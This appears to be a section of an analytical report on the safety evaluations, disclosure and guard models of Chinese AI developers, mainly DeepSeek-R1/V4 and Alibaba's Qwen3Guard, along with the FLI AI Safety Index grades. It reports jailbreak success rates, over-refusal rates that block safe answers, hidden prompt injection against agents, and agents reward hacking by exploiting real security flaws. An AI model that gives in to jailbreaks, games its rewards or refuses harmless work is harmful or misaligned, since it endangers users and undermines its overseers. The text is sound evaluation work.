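| Simple Safety Tests | Plainly dangerous requests, such as on suicide, child abuse and fraud | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ | Social bias, for example by age, religion or race | 96.6 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Attacks that Anthropic collected while testing its own model | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
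| XSTest | Harmful questions, and harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Questions on 61 specific types of risk | 94.8 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text | 89.3 (35.0) | 72.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Average | | 95.0 (85.9) | 92.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models, and Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model from Alibaba. On average, R1 scores about as well as any of them. But DeepSeek reports a score without the filters only for HarmBench, where R1 falls from 89.3 to 35.0. The lower average of 85.9 uses that score and leaves the other five unchanged. DeepSeek does not say whether any filter was active for those five, so 85.9 may not fully reflect how the model performs without filters.

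DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. When asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", for example, R1 supplied them. Reproducing lyrics is much less harmful than helping someone build a weapon, so it matters whether such questions account for most of the failures. DeepSeek gives no breakdown by type of question, so readers cannot check. The other companies' models were also asked the copyright questions, and all of them scored above 70.

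DeepSeek also scored R1 on its final answers alone, with the reasoning hidden. Without filters, R1 got 58.0 on HarmBench under this method. The 23-point gap between the two scores suggests that R1 often wrote harmful material in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer. Someone running the downloaded model can read both the reasoning and the answer.

DeepSeek changed the grader for HarmBench too. It found that the usual grader, a relatively small version of Llama 2, gave unreliable results, so it used a newer version of GPT-4o instead. This seems a reasonable correction, but it means these HarmBench scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers.

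### DeepSeek's own questions

Public benchmarks differ in their languages, sizes and marking methods, so DeepSeek built its own. It divided safety problems into 28 subcategories in four groups: 8 on discrimination, 11 on illegal and criminal behaviour, 5 on harmful behaviour such as invading privacy, and 4 on ethics in family, marriage, education and work. Staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages.

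GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe answer responds to the question, acknowledges the ethical risk and gives suitable warnings. DeepSeek ranks a refusal below a safe answer, because the user learns nothing about the danger, but above an unsafe one. In a sample that people also marked, GPT-4o agreed with them more than 95 percent of the time.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each group, followed by the overall percentages of unsafe answers and refusals.

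| Model | Discrimination | Illegal | Harmful | Ethics | All unsafe | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 14.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 8.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 25.4 |
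| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 9.1 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 27.3 |

Without the risk control system, R1 had the highest overall rate of unsafe answers in the table, about one in four. Adding the system, as in the hosted version, cut that rate by two thirds, to 8.5 percent, but raised refusals from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. The share of safe answers fell from 69.2 to 64.2 percent, which means that the system also blocked some questions that R1 had answered safely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave slightly more unsafe answers than the hosted R1 but rarely refused, so it answered safely 85.7 percent of the time.

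DeepSeek concludes from this table that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". That is true only of the hosted service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6 percent of them. On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent, a higher rate than it had on discrimination or ethics and the highest of any model tested on illegal behaviour. The conclusion could easily mislead someone who downloads the weights.

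DeepSeek wrote questions for 28 subcategories but published scores for only the four groups, so there is no separate score for cybercrime, for example. GPT-4o disagreed with human markers up to 5 percent of the time, so small differences, such as the one between hosted R1 and o1, do not mean much.

The questions cover much of the same ground as the filing's 31 risks. R1 without filters avoided an unsafe answer on 74.8 percent of them, while the filing's pass mark is 90 percent. This does not show that R1 failed its filing or should have, because the filing would have used different questions and markers, and a model can perform quite differently on two tests of similar subjects.

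### Fifty languages

To see whether R1 was less safe in other languages, DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages, using language models and human checks. It translated the full set into widely used languages and a sample into the others, for a total of 9,330 questions.

This evaluation used a different scoring system, which gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The final score was the percentage of possible points. Across all the languages, R1 scored 74.2 on its own and 85.9 with risk control, while V3 scored 75.3 and 86.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 88.3, and GPT-4o scored 75.2. DeepSeek concluded that its hosted service had reached the state of the art in multilingual safety and that the model without risk control was moderately safe.

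This system gives a refusal four fifths of the points it gives a safe answer, so a model that refused every question would score 80. That is higher than R1's score without filters and only about six points below the hosted service's. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how useful the answers were.

DeepSeek called a language high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60 in it. R1 had no high-risk languages, and its lowest score without filters was 66.8, in Vietnamese. V3 had one high-risk language, Somali, and GPT-4o had two, Tibetan and Amharic. This counts in R1's favour, because developers often test mainly in English and models can be much weaker in other languages. But it shows only that R1 was about equally unsafe in every language.

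### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, combined them at random with its own safety questions, and gave the resulting prompts to the same models. GPT-4o again graded the answers, with instructions that focused more on manipulation. The percentages of safe answers in this table are 100% minus the percentages of unsafe answers and refusals.

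| Model | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks | Safe, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
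| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |

Without filters, jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate from 25.2 to 85.9 percent. No other model in the table came close to that. With risk control, the rate under jailbreaks was 4.3 percent, lower than for ordinary questions. DeepSeek does not explain why jailbreaks would lower the hosted service's unsafe rate. The jailbreak text probably contains more of the listed keywords, so the system sends more of these conversations to V3 for review.

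DeepSeek's hosted R1 service gives unsafe answers to about 4.3 percent of jailbroken questions, refuses 87.3 percent and answers 8.4 percent safely. The downloaded weights, run without filters, give unsafe answers to about 85.9 percent, refuse 1.9 percent and answer 12.2 percent safely. The filters, which stay on DeepSeek's servers, stop about 95 percent of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions and about 66 percent of those to ordinary questions. R1's training therefore accounts for a fair amount of the hosted service's safety on ordinary questions, but very little on jailbroken ones.

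DeepSeek says that open models such as its own and Qwen have more serious problems with jailbreaks than closed ones because people run them without a risk control system. The table supports this only partly. Qwen2.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3 without filters was only somewhat worse, at 36.4 percent. V3 and R1 were built from the same base model, so the difference between V3's 36.4 percent and R1's 85.9 percent must come mostly from DeepSeek's later training of R1 to reason. This suggests a problem with R1 in particular, which openness only made easier to see.

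The figures for other companies' models include the effects of any outside filters those companies use, while the figures for R1 alone do not. This puts R1 at a disadvantage, although it does not affect the comparison with V3. Because GPT-4o is a closed model, nobody outside OpenAI can measure how it would do without its filters. DeepSeek also produced these results itself, though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested R1 independently.

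### DeepSeek's conclusions and advice

DeepSeek summarized its results in a statement on ethics and safety, which it also added to the revised preprint. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to GPT-4o's, and says the risk control system raises it to a "superior standard". DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that the model's reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

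The comparison with GPT-4o is fair for ordinary questions and for the test in 50 languages, where the two were close, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 without filters gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often. DeepSeek is blunter in one part of the supplement, where it puts both R1 without risk control and GPT-4o among the "relatively unsafe models".

DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to build a similar risk control system, and suggests adapting the safety standards to their own needs. This is sensible, and the published review instructions give them a start, but they would still have to write a keyword list and run a second model to do the reviewing. DeepSeek used V3, which has 671 billion parameters and would be hard for a small company to run alongside R1. Such a company could use a smaller model, though DeepSeek did not test how well one would work.

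The advice also works only if the people running the service want it to be safe. Someone who downloads R1 to get help with a crime has no reason to install filters, so the rows without risk control are the relevant ones for that person.

### What DeepSeek did not test

The safety report is almost entirely about whether R1 gives unacceptable answers, which is close to what the filing calls for. It does not measure frontier risks. DeepSeek asked R1 about cybercrime but did not test whether R1 could help carry out an attack, and none of the 28 subcategories deals with biological or chemical weapons. The report also does not cover whether R1 deceives its testers or could copy itself to other machines.

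DeepSeek did measure some knowledge that might matter for frontier risks, but it presents the results as evidence of R1's ability. R1 answered 71.5 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, while human experts with web access scored 81.2 percent. A test for frontier risks would have to measure how much more R1 helps a person with bad intentions than a textbook or search engine would, and DeepSeek reports no such test. The closest it comes is a remark that reasoning makes a plan for explosives more workable, for which it gives no figures.

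The evaluation also does not test how much of R1's safety training survives fine-tuning on harmful examples, though DeepSeek names such fine-tuning as a danger. Z.ai and Concordia AI later recommended this test for open-weight models before release.

The report also does not cover agents. DeepSeek says in the revised preprint that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, which is probably why. Other developers can still build agents on R1, and an agent that reads web pages or emails might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. DeepSeek's evaluation does not test for this, because all its questions come from the user.

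DeepSeek also reports no safety scores for the six smaller models it released with R1, only scores in mathematics, science and coding. It made them by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own answers. They are cheaper to run than R1, and so easier for individuals to use. DeepSeek did not put them through the reinforcement learning that included the harmlessness reward. The supplement does not show whether they picked up some caution from R1's answers or lost some that the original Qwen and Llama models had.

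### Criticism and replies

A researcher in AI governance published a commentary on the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. It makes three safety-related criticisms. DeepSeek says little about where its training data came from, how it collected them or whether they contain bias. The safety evaluation is thorough but static, so it cannot catch attacks that malicious users devise later. The paper also does not discuss who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

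The criticism that the tests were static is valid for the hosted service. The 2,232 templates were fixed, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will rewrite the request and try again, so the 4.3 percent figure probably understates how often the service can be made to give unsafe answers. This matters less for the downloaded weights, because the fixed templates got unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time, which leaves a more inventive attacker little room to do better.

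In the paper, DeepSeek advises developers to add their own filters, which implicitly makes whoever runs a service responsible for its safety. It does not say what happens if they ignore the advice, or whether it would act if a model proved more dangerous than it thought.

DeepSeek does not seem to have replied to the commentary. It did answer a related question about data from referees who had heard the suspicion that R1 learned from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, its researchers said that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the base model would have absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Tunstall could not be certain, but he noted that other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's method, so copying would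 not have been necessary. DeepSeek still did not publish the training data, and the commentary's point about sources and bias still applies.

### Evaluations that DeepSeek did not publish

DeepSeek may know more about frontier risks than it reports in its paper. Chow reported in the South China Morning Post in 2025, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, that the company had tested its models internally for such risks, particularly self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The source was one anonymous person familiar with the matter. Chow could not establish when the tests took place or which models they covered, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. The company has not published the results.

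One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek had signed, in December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance's pledge to test rigorously.

Chow contrasts DeepSeek with Anthropic and OpenAI, which regularly publish their findings on frontier risks. If DeepSeek ran its tests before September 2025, it had results on two of the risks missing from the Nature supplement and chose to leave them out, though it could not have included them if it ran the tests later. Either way, it has withheld the results that would be most useful to outsiders. From its self-replication figures, for instance, they could learn whether DeepSeek's testers saw the same warning signs as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

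## Safety sections in technical reports and model cards

DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 eight months after releasing the model. Anyone choosing a model on the day it comes out depends on the technical report and the model card. DeepSeek's report on its 2026 flagship, V4, has no section on safety. Concordia AI reviewed ten of the largest Chinese developers and found that five had published a safety evaluation with a model at least once.

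### What a full safety section would cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition, it looked for six things in how each company tests its current flagship model. They also make a reasonable checklist for a report's safety section:

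- **Dangerous-capability evaluations.** The developer measures whether the model can do things such as attack computer systems, copy itself without help or run an influence campaign.
- **Elicitation.** The developer explains how hard its testers tried to bring those abilities out. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain request might succeed with better tools and ten attempts, so a low score means little without this information.
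- **Human uplift trials.** The developer runs an experiment with people. One group might plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another with only a search engine, and the difference between their results is the uplift.
- **Independent review.** Outside experts check the developer's own evaluations.
- **External testing before release.** Outside testers get access to the model before the public does.
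- **Bug bounties.** The developer pays people who find and report safety flaws.

All six concern severe harms or checks by outsiders. The index puts ordinary safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, under a different heading, along with most safeguards.

DeepSeek's supplement on R1 covers little of this list. It comes closest on independent review, which Nature's referees more or less provided, but only after DeepSeek had released the weights.

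### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview of two open-weight models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Its main text is more than 40 pages long, with chapters on architecture, computing systems, the two stages of training and test results. No heading in the table of contents mentions safety. Another chapter may contain a remark on it, but safety tests on the scale of R1's would be unlikely to appear without a heading.

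| Document | Date | Safety section | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint on R1 | January 2025 | No | Scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge |
| Nature paper on R1, with its supplement | September 2025 | Yes | Six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions in 50 languages, 2,232 jailbreak templates, and the review instructions used in its filters |
| Report on the V4 preview | 2026 | None in the contents list | Standard benchmarks, and tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding |

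DeepSeek published more about safety after R1 went through peer review, then returned to its earlier practice with V4. R1's referees had asked for more on safety, while the V4 report was a preprint and had no referees. The timing is consistent with peer review having made the difference, but two models are too few to prove it.

The gap matters more for V4 than it did for R1 because V4 can use tools. DeepSeek tested V4 as an agent on web search and coding, and the training chapter describes the sandboxes the company built for agents, sealed-off environments where a model can run programs without affecting real systems. An evaluator could test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in a similar environment.

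DeepSeek says that V4-Pro in its strongest mode trails the best closed models by about three to six months on reasoning. It also reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on its internal agent tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber-offence tests of early 2026. Coding and breaking into computers both take skill with code and tools over many steps, though a good coding agent is not necessarily good at hacking. If DeepSeek's claims are right, it released the weights of a model whose ability to attack computer systems was worth measuring, and its report gives no sign that it measured this.

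The V4 report is also vague on how DeepSeek trained the model to avoid harm. For R1, DeepSeek disclosed 12,000 harmlessness questions and a separate reward model to score the answers. V4's training worked differently:

1. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, starting with examples of good work in that field.
2. It improved each specialist by reinforcement learning, with reward models suited to the field.
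3. It trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, which gave it V4.

The introduction to DeepSeek's V4 report gives mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following as examples of specialist fields. It does not mention harmlessness, though there may have been a harmlessness specialist too. DeepSeek's hosted service still has to meet the content rules of the filing, which gives the company a strong reason to do some harmlessness training. But a company that downloads V4 cannot tell from the report's summary of training how much was done.

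The same company would also have no equivalent of R1's jailbreak figures, from which a business could judge whether it needed to build filters.

DeepSeek has still done other kinds of safety research. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Research on a training problem like this may not tell users how a particular model behaves.

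### How many companies publish an evaluation

Concordia AI's 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to podcast host Nathan Labenz, who discussed the report in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Concordia reviewed the disclosure practices of ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, though not necessarily for every release, while the other five had not done so at all.

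Ten companies make up most of China's frontier AI developers. Labenz estimated that China and the United States each have about 10 to 12 developers at or near the frontier, defined generously.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6 percent looks much worse, but both counts can be right because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. If a company released 80 models and published safety results for three of them, Concordia would count it among the five that disclose, while SemiAnalysis would record results for under 4 percent of its releases. SemiAnalysis also went back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, while Concordia looked only at the latest year.

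The count by release is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a particular model, because a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. For example, R1's results are public, but DeepSeek changed the architecture, size and training method before V4, so there is no reason to expect V4 to give unsafe answers at the same rates.

Concordia's count better shows whether the practice is spreading among companies. In its review of 2024, Concordia judged that companies disclosed too little about their safety practices to analyse. Two years later, half of the ten companies had published at least one evaluation. This is probably progress, although Concordia did not publish a comparable count for 2024.

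Neither count measures how good the evaluations were. Labenz described the five companies' documents as in the spirit of the model cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which is a loose description. A red-team comparison like the one in Moonshot's Kimi K2 report counts as an evaluation, as would a full set of biological and cyber tests. A developer could get onto Concordia's list by testing only for content safety, as DeepSeek did with R1.

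Timing is another weakness, since most of the results SemiAnalysis found came out after launch day. For an open-weight model, the date the weights go online matters more, and it can be some way from the launch. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design. If a developer published its safety results at the start of such a gap, outsiders would have ten days to examine them and test the hosted model before the weights were released, which cannot be undone. Results that come out months later can still help users add filters, but they cannot affect the decision to release.

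### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than either count. It scores companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks, as listed above |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy, past incidents and military use |
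| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and governs severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models work, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation |

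The institute chose nine companies, mainly for their April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Three are Chinese: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection. The index does not cover Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent, so four of the seven main Chinese developers have no grade.

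Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. They relied mostly on public material such as model cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. A panel of seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The panel includes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Members graded only the domains they knew well and could decide how to weight each indicator.

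The institute converted the panel members' letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The institute seems to round down when converting scores back to letters, because OpenAI got a C with 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. An F would therefore be any score below 0.7. If three panel members gave a company D, F and F for risk assessment, the average would be 0.33 and the published grade would be F, although one of them saw some merit in the company's work.

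### The grades

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies. The table lists its overall grades beside the newer ones, followed by the newer grades by domain.

| Company | Dec 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
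|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
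| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies that failed come from the United States, China and France, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. The institute's scores partly support this. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and Mistral scored lower than any Chinese company. But all three Chinese companies are in the bottom five, with scores of 0.9 or lower, while the top three companies, all American, scored above 2.

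Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average, and that without them much of the reported difference in safety would disappear. He was mainly discussing how well safeguards resist misuse, but the index provides a rough check on the broader claim. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the difference to 0.59. Without Google DeepMind as well, the remaining American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only 0.25 above the Chinese companies. The scores therefore support his claim fairly well if Google is counted among the leaders.

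All three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, failed risk assessment, the domain closest to the safety section of a technical report. The panel graded tests for dangerous capabilities on current flagship models, whereas DeepSeek's long evaluation in the R1 supplement covered unacceptable answers from a model released in January 2025.

DeepSeek's overall grade also fell the most of the three, from a D (which starts at 1.0) to 0.47. The institute added two indicators in the new edition, on safety incidents and military use, but both belong to current harms, which counts for only a sixth of the total, so they can't explain a half-point fall on their own. The addition of a new panel member may also have moved the averages a little.

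The written assessments give more detail on the Chinese companies:

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety framework published by June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Public policy for whistleblowers | No | No | No |
| Answered the institute's survey | Yes | No | No |
| Credit from the institute | More open than its Chinese peers; some safety research built into products; some preparation for incidents and for risks from models used inside the company | Better benchmark results than expected; more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave; safety work by both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team | None listed |

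Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI came out too late for this edition.

The institute advised the three companies, in identical words, to publish a framework, set up a whistleblower channel, and stop relying on government guidance as their strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. One quoted comment described that strategy as "complete passivity". The institute also wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership". This suggests that they got some of their credit for things Chinese law requires of every company.

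### Whether the graders reward documents

The index would probably give a better grade to a company that publishes a polished framework and ignores it than to one that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing. The institute largely concedes this problem. It writes that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor safety work. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

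Only a sixth of the index's overall score comes from current harms, the one domain in which outsiders' tests of a model's behaviour play a large part. The Chinese companies did best in this domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, behind only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek got a D-, level with Meta and ahead of xAI and Mistral.

By contrast, several of the ten information-sharing indicators reward participation. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Others cover reporting to a G7 process and signing a European Union code of practice, and China belongs to neither bloc. A Chinese company could lose marks on these indicators without its models being any more dangerous, though Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek could have answered the survey, as Z.ai did.

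The institute tried to correct for such differences by giving the panel a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain, so that members would not judge Chinese companies purely by American and European customs. Outsiders cannot check how well this worked because the individual grades are confidential.

xAI has published a safety framework and got a higher grade in that category than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but it ranked below both overall, largely because it failed on current harms. The panel also marked frameworks down for weak content. Even Anthropic got only a B- after it weakened its promise to pause development, and the institute criticized frameworks across the industry for lacking measurable thresholds and independent audits.

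The good grades on current harms also warrant some caution. The institute itself describes its benchmark results as a floor. R1, for example, scored about as well as its American rivals on public safety benchmarks but gave unsafe answers to most jailbroken questions. A C- based partly on benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out that anyone with a little persistence can misuse the model.

For open-weight models, the index should also count publishing as part of a developer's safety conduct. A company that hosts its own model can act on private test results by changing its filters, which benefits users even if they never see the results. People who download the weights need to know how the model behaves to protect their own users, so a developer that withholds its results skips a step that matters for safety. An F for risk assessment may therefore accurately reflect the information available to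 people who download a company's models, even if it is unfair to the company's internal testers.

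## Alignment and safety research by the developers

Chinese developers also publish research on methods, such as filtering harmful text or alignment, which means training a model to do what its makers intend. Other developers can copy the methods and sometimes download the tools.

The companies' most detailed recent work covers content safety and models that cheat during training. Cheating is mainly a model quality problem, but at DeepSeek it has begun to overlap with frontier risks because some agents cheated by exploiting real security flaws.

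### Qwen3Guard

DeepSeek advised companies that run R1 to build their own filters, but left them to find a model that could do the reviewing. Alibaba's Qwen team published a family of such models, Qwen3Guard, in autumn 2025. These guard models label the safety of users' requests and other models' answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two faults in earlier guard models that the team set out to fix. The earlier models used only two labels, safe and unsafe, although people disagree about where the line falls. They could also label an answer only once it was finished, by which time a chatbot user has usually read it.

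Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A company with a homework app for children might use strict mode to block a violent scene from a novel, while a service for fiction writers would use loose mode to allow it.

The model also names the type of harm. There are nine categories:

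- violence, including how to make weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking or theft
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as discrimination and harassment
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks, for requests only

This is a content safety tool, and its categories overlap heavily with the filing's 31 risks. It has no category for biological or chemical weapons, though a request for help with such weapons would presumably count as violence. The team defines the political category as deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. This is narrower than the filing's list, which starts with subverting state power. How narrowly the trained model applies this definition depends on its training examples.

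Those examples numbered more than 1.19 million, about 27 percent of them in Chinese and 22 percent in English. The team wrote some of the requests in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The team got harmful answers from base models, which have not had safety training, because models with that training rarely give them. It then labeled each example by a vote among several Qwen models.

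Few of the examples were controversial, so the team had to find more:

1. It split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two models on half A. One saw extra safe examples and the other saw extra unsafe ones, so that one became stricter than the other.
3. Both models labelled half B. Where they disagreed, the example became controversial.
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.
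5. It then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labelling mistakes across the whole set.

The team contradicts itself on the second step, first reporting that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, then saying that the model with extra safe examples was the strict one. The second statement is probably a slip. The method works either way because it only needs two models that lean in opposite directions, but anyone repeating it would have to check which statement is correct.

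### How well it labels text

The team compared Qwen3Guard with other guard models on public benchmarks and a few of its own tests. The F1 scores, out of 100, combine how much of the harmful text a model catches with how often it is right when it flags something. The second row is calculated from the team's strict-mode results, and the other rows are the team's own averages.

| Guard model | English requests | English answers | Chinese requests | Chinese answers |
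|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each test | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode on every test | 86.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, better mode on each test | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 84.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 61.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 63.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 44.1 | 56.5 |

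For its headline averages, the Qwen3Guard team used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, so Qwen3Guard had two attempts at every test while its rivals had one. If the 8B model stays in one mode, it scores about 86 on English requests, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. The team argues that benchmarks follow different policies, and that WildGuard, for example, suits one benchmark but is far too cautious for another. This argument has some merit, because an operator who knows which policy they want can choose the right mode. But on English requests, Qwen3Guard's claim to be the best depends on choosing the better mode for each benchmark. On English answers, it leads in either mode.

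Qwen3Guard's large lead on Chinese requests comes mostly from one test, which Alibaba wrote in-house on politically sensitive subjects. The test has 1,412 requests and 4,038 answers. On the requests, the 8B model scored 88.6 in strict mode, PolyGuard scored 48.3, and every other rival scored below 20. On the other two Chinese request tests, Qwen3Guard averaged 83.4, using its better mode on each, and PolyGuard averaged 78.5. The other guard models' makers probably never trained them on Alibaba's political policy, so the in-house test mainly shows that Qwen3Guard had learned it.

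Qwen3Guard's smallest version may matter most to people who run open-weight models. It has 0.6 billion parameters, and its English scores are only about two points below those of the 8B version. DeepSeek's hosted filter uses V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek did not test how well a smaller reviewer would work. Qwen3Guard's results suggest that a small company could afford a reasonable filter, but they don't show that the 0.6B version would stop as many jailbroken answers as V3 does, because the two companies ran different tests.

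Alibaba released the weights of all the Qwen3Guard models, along with some of its hand-labelled test data, under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Outside researchers have since used the models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, relies on the 8B version, and *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of guard model, includes Qwen3Guard among the systems it compares. Anyone who uses Qwen3Guard gets Alibaba's categories, including the political one, but the model names the category each time it flags something, so operators can ignore political flags.

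### Checking an answer while the model writes it

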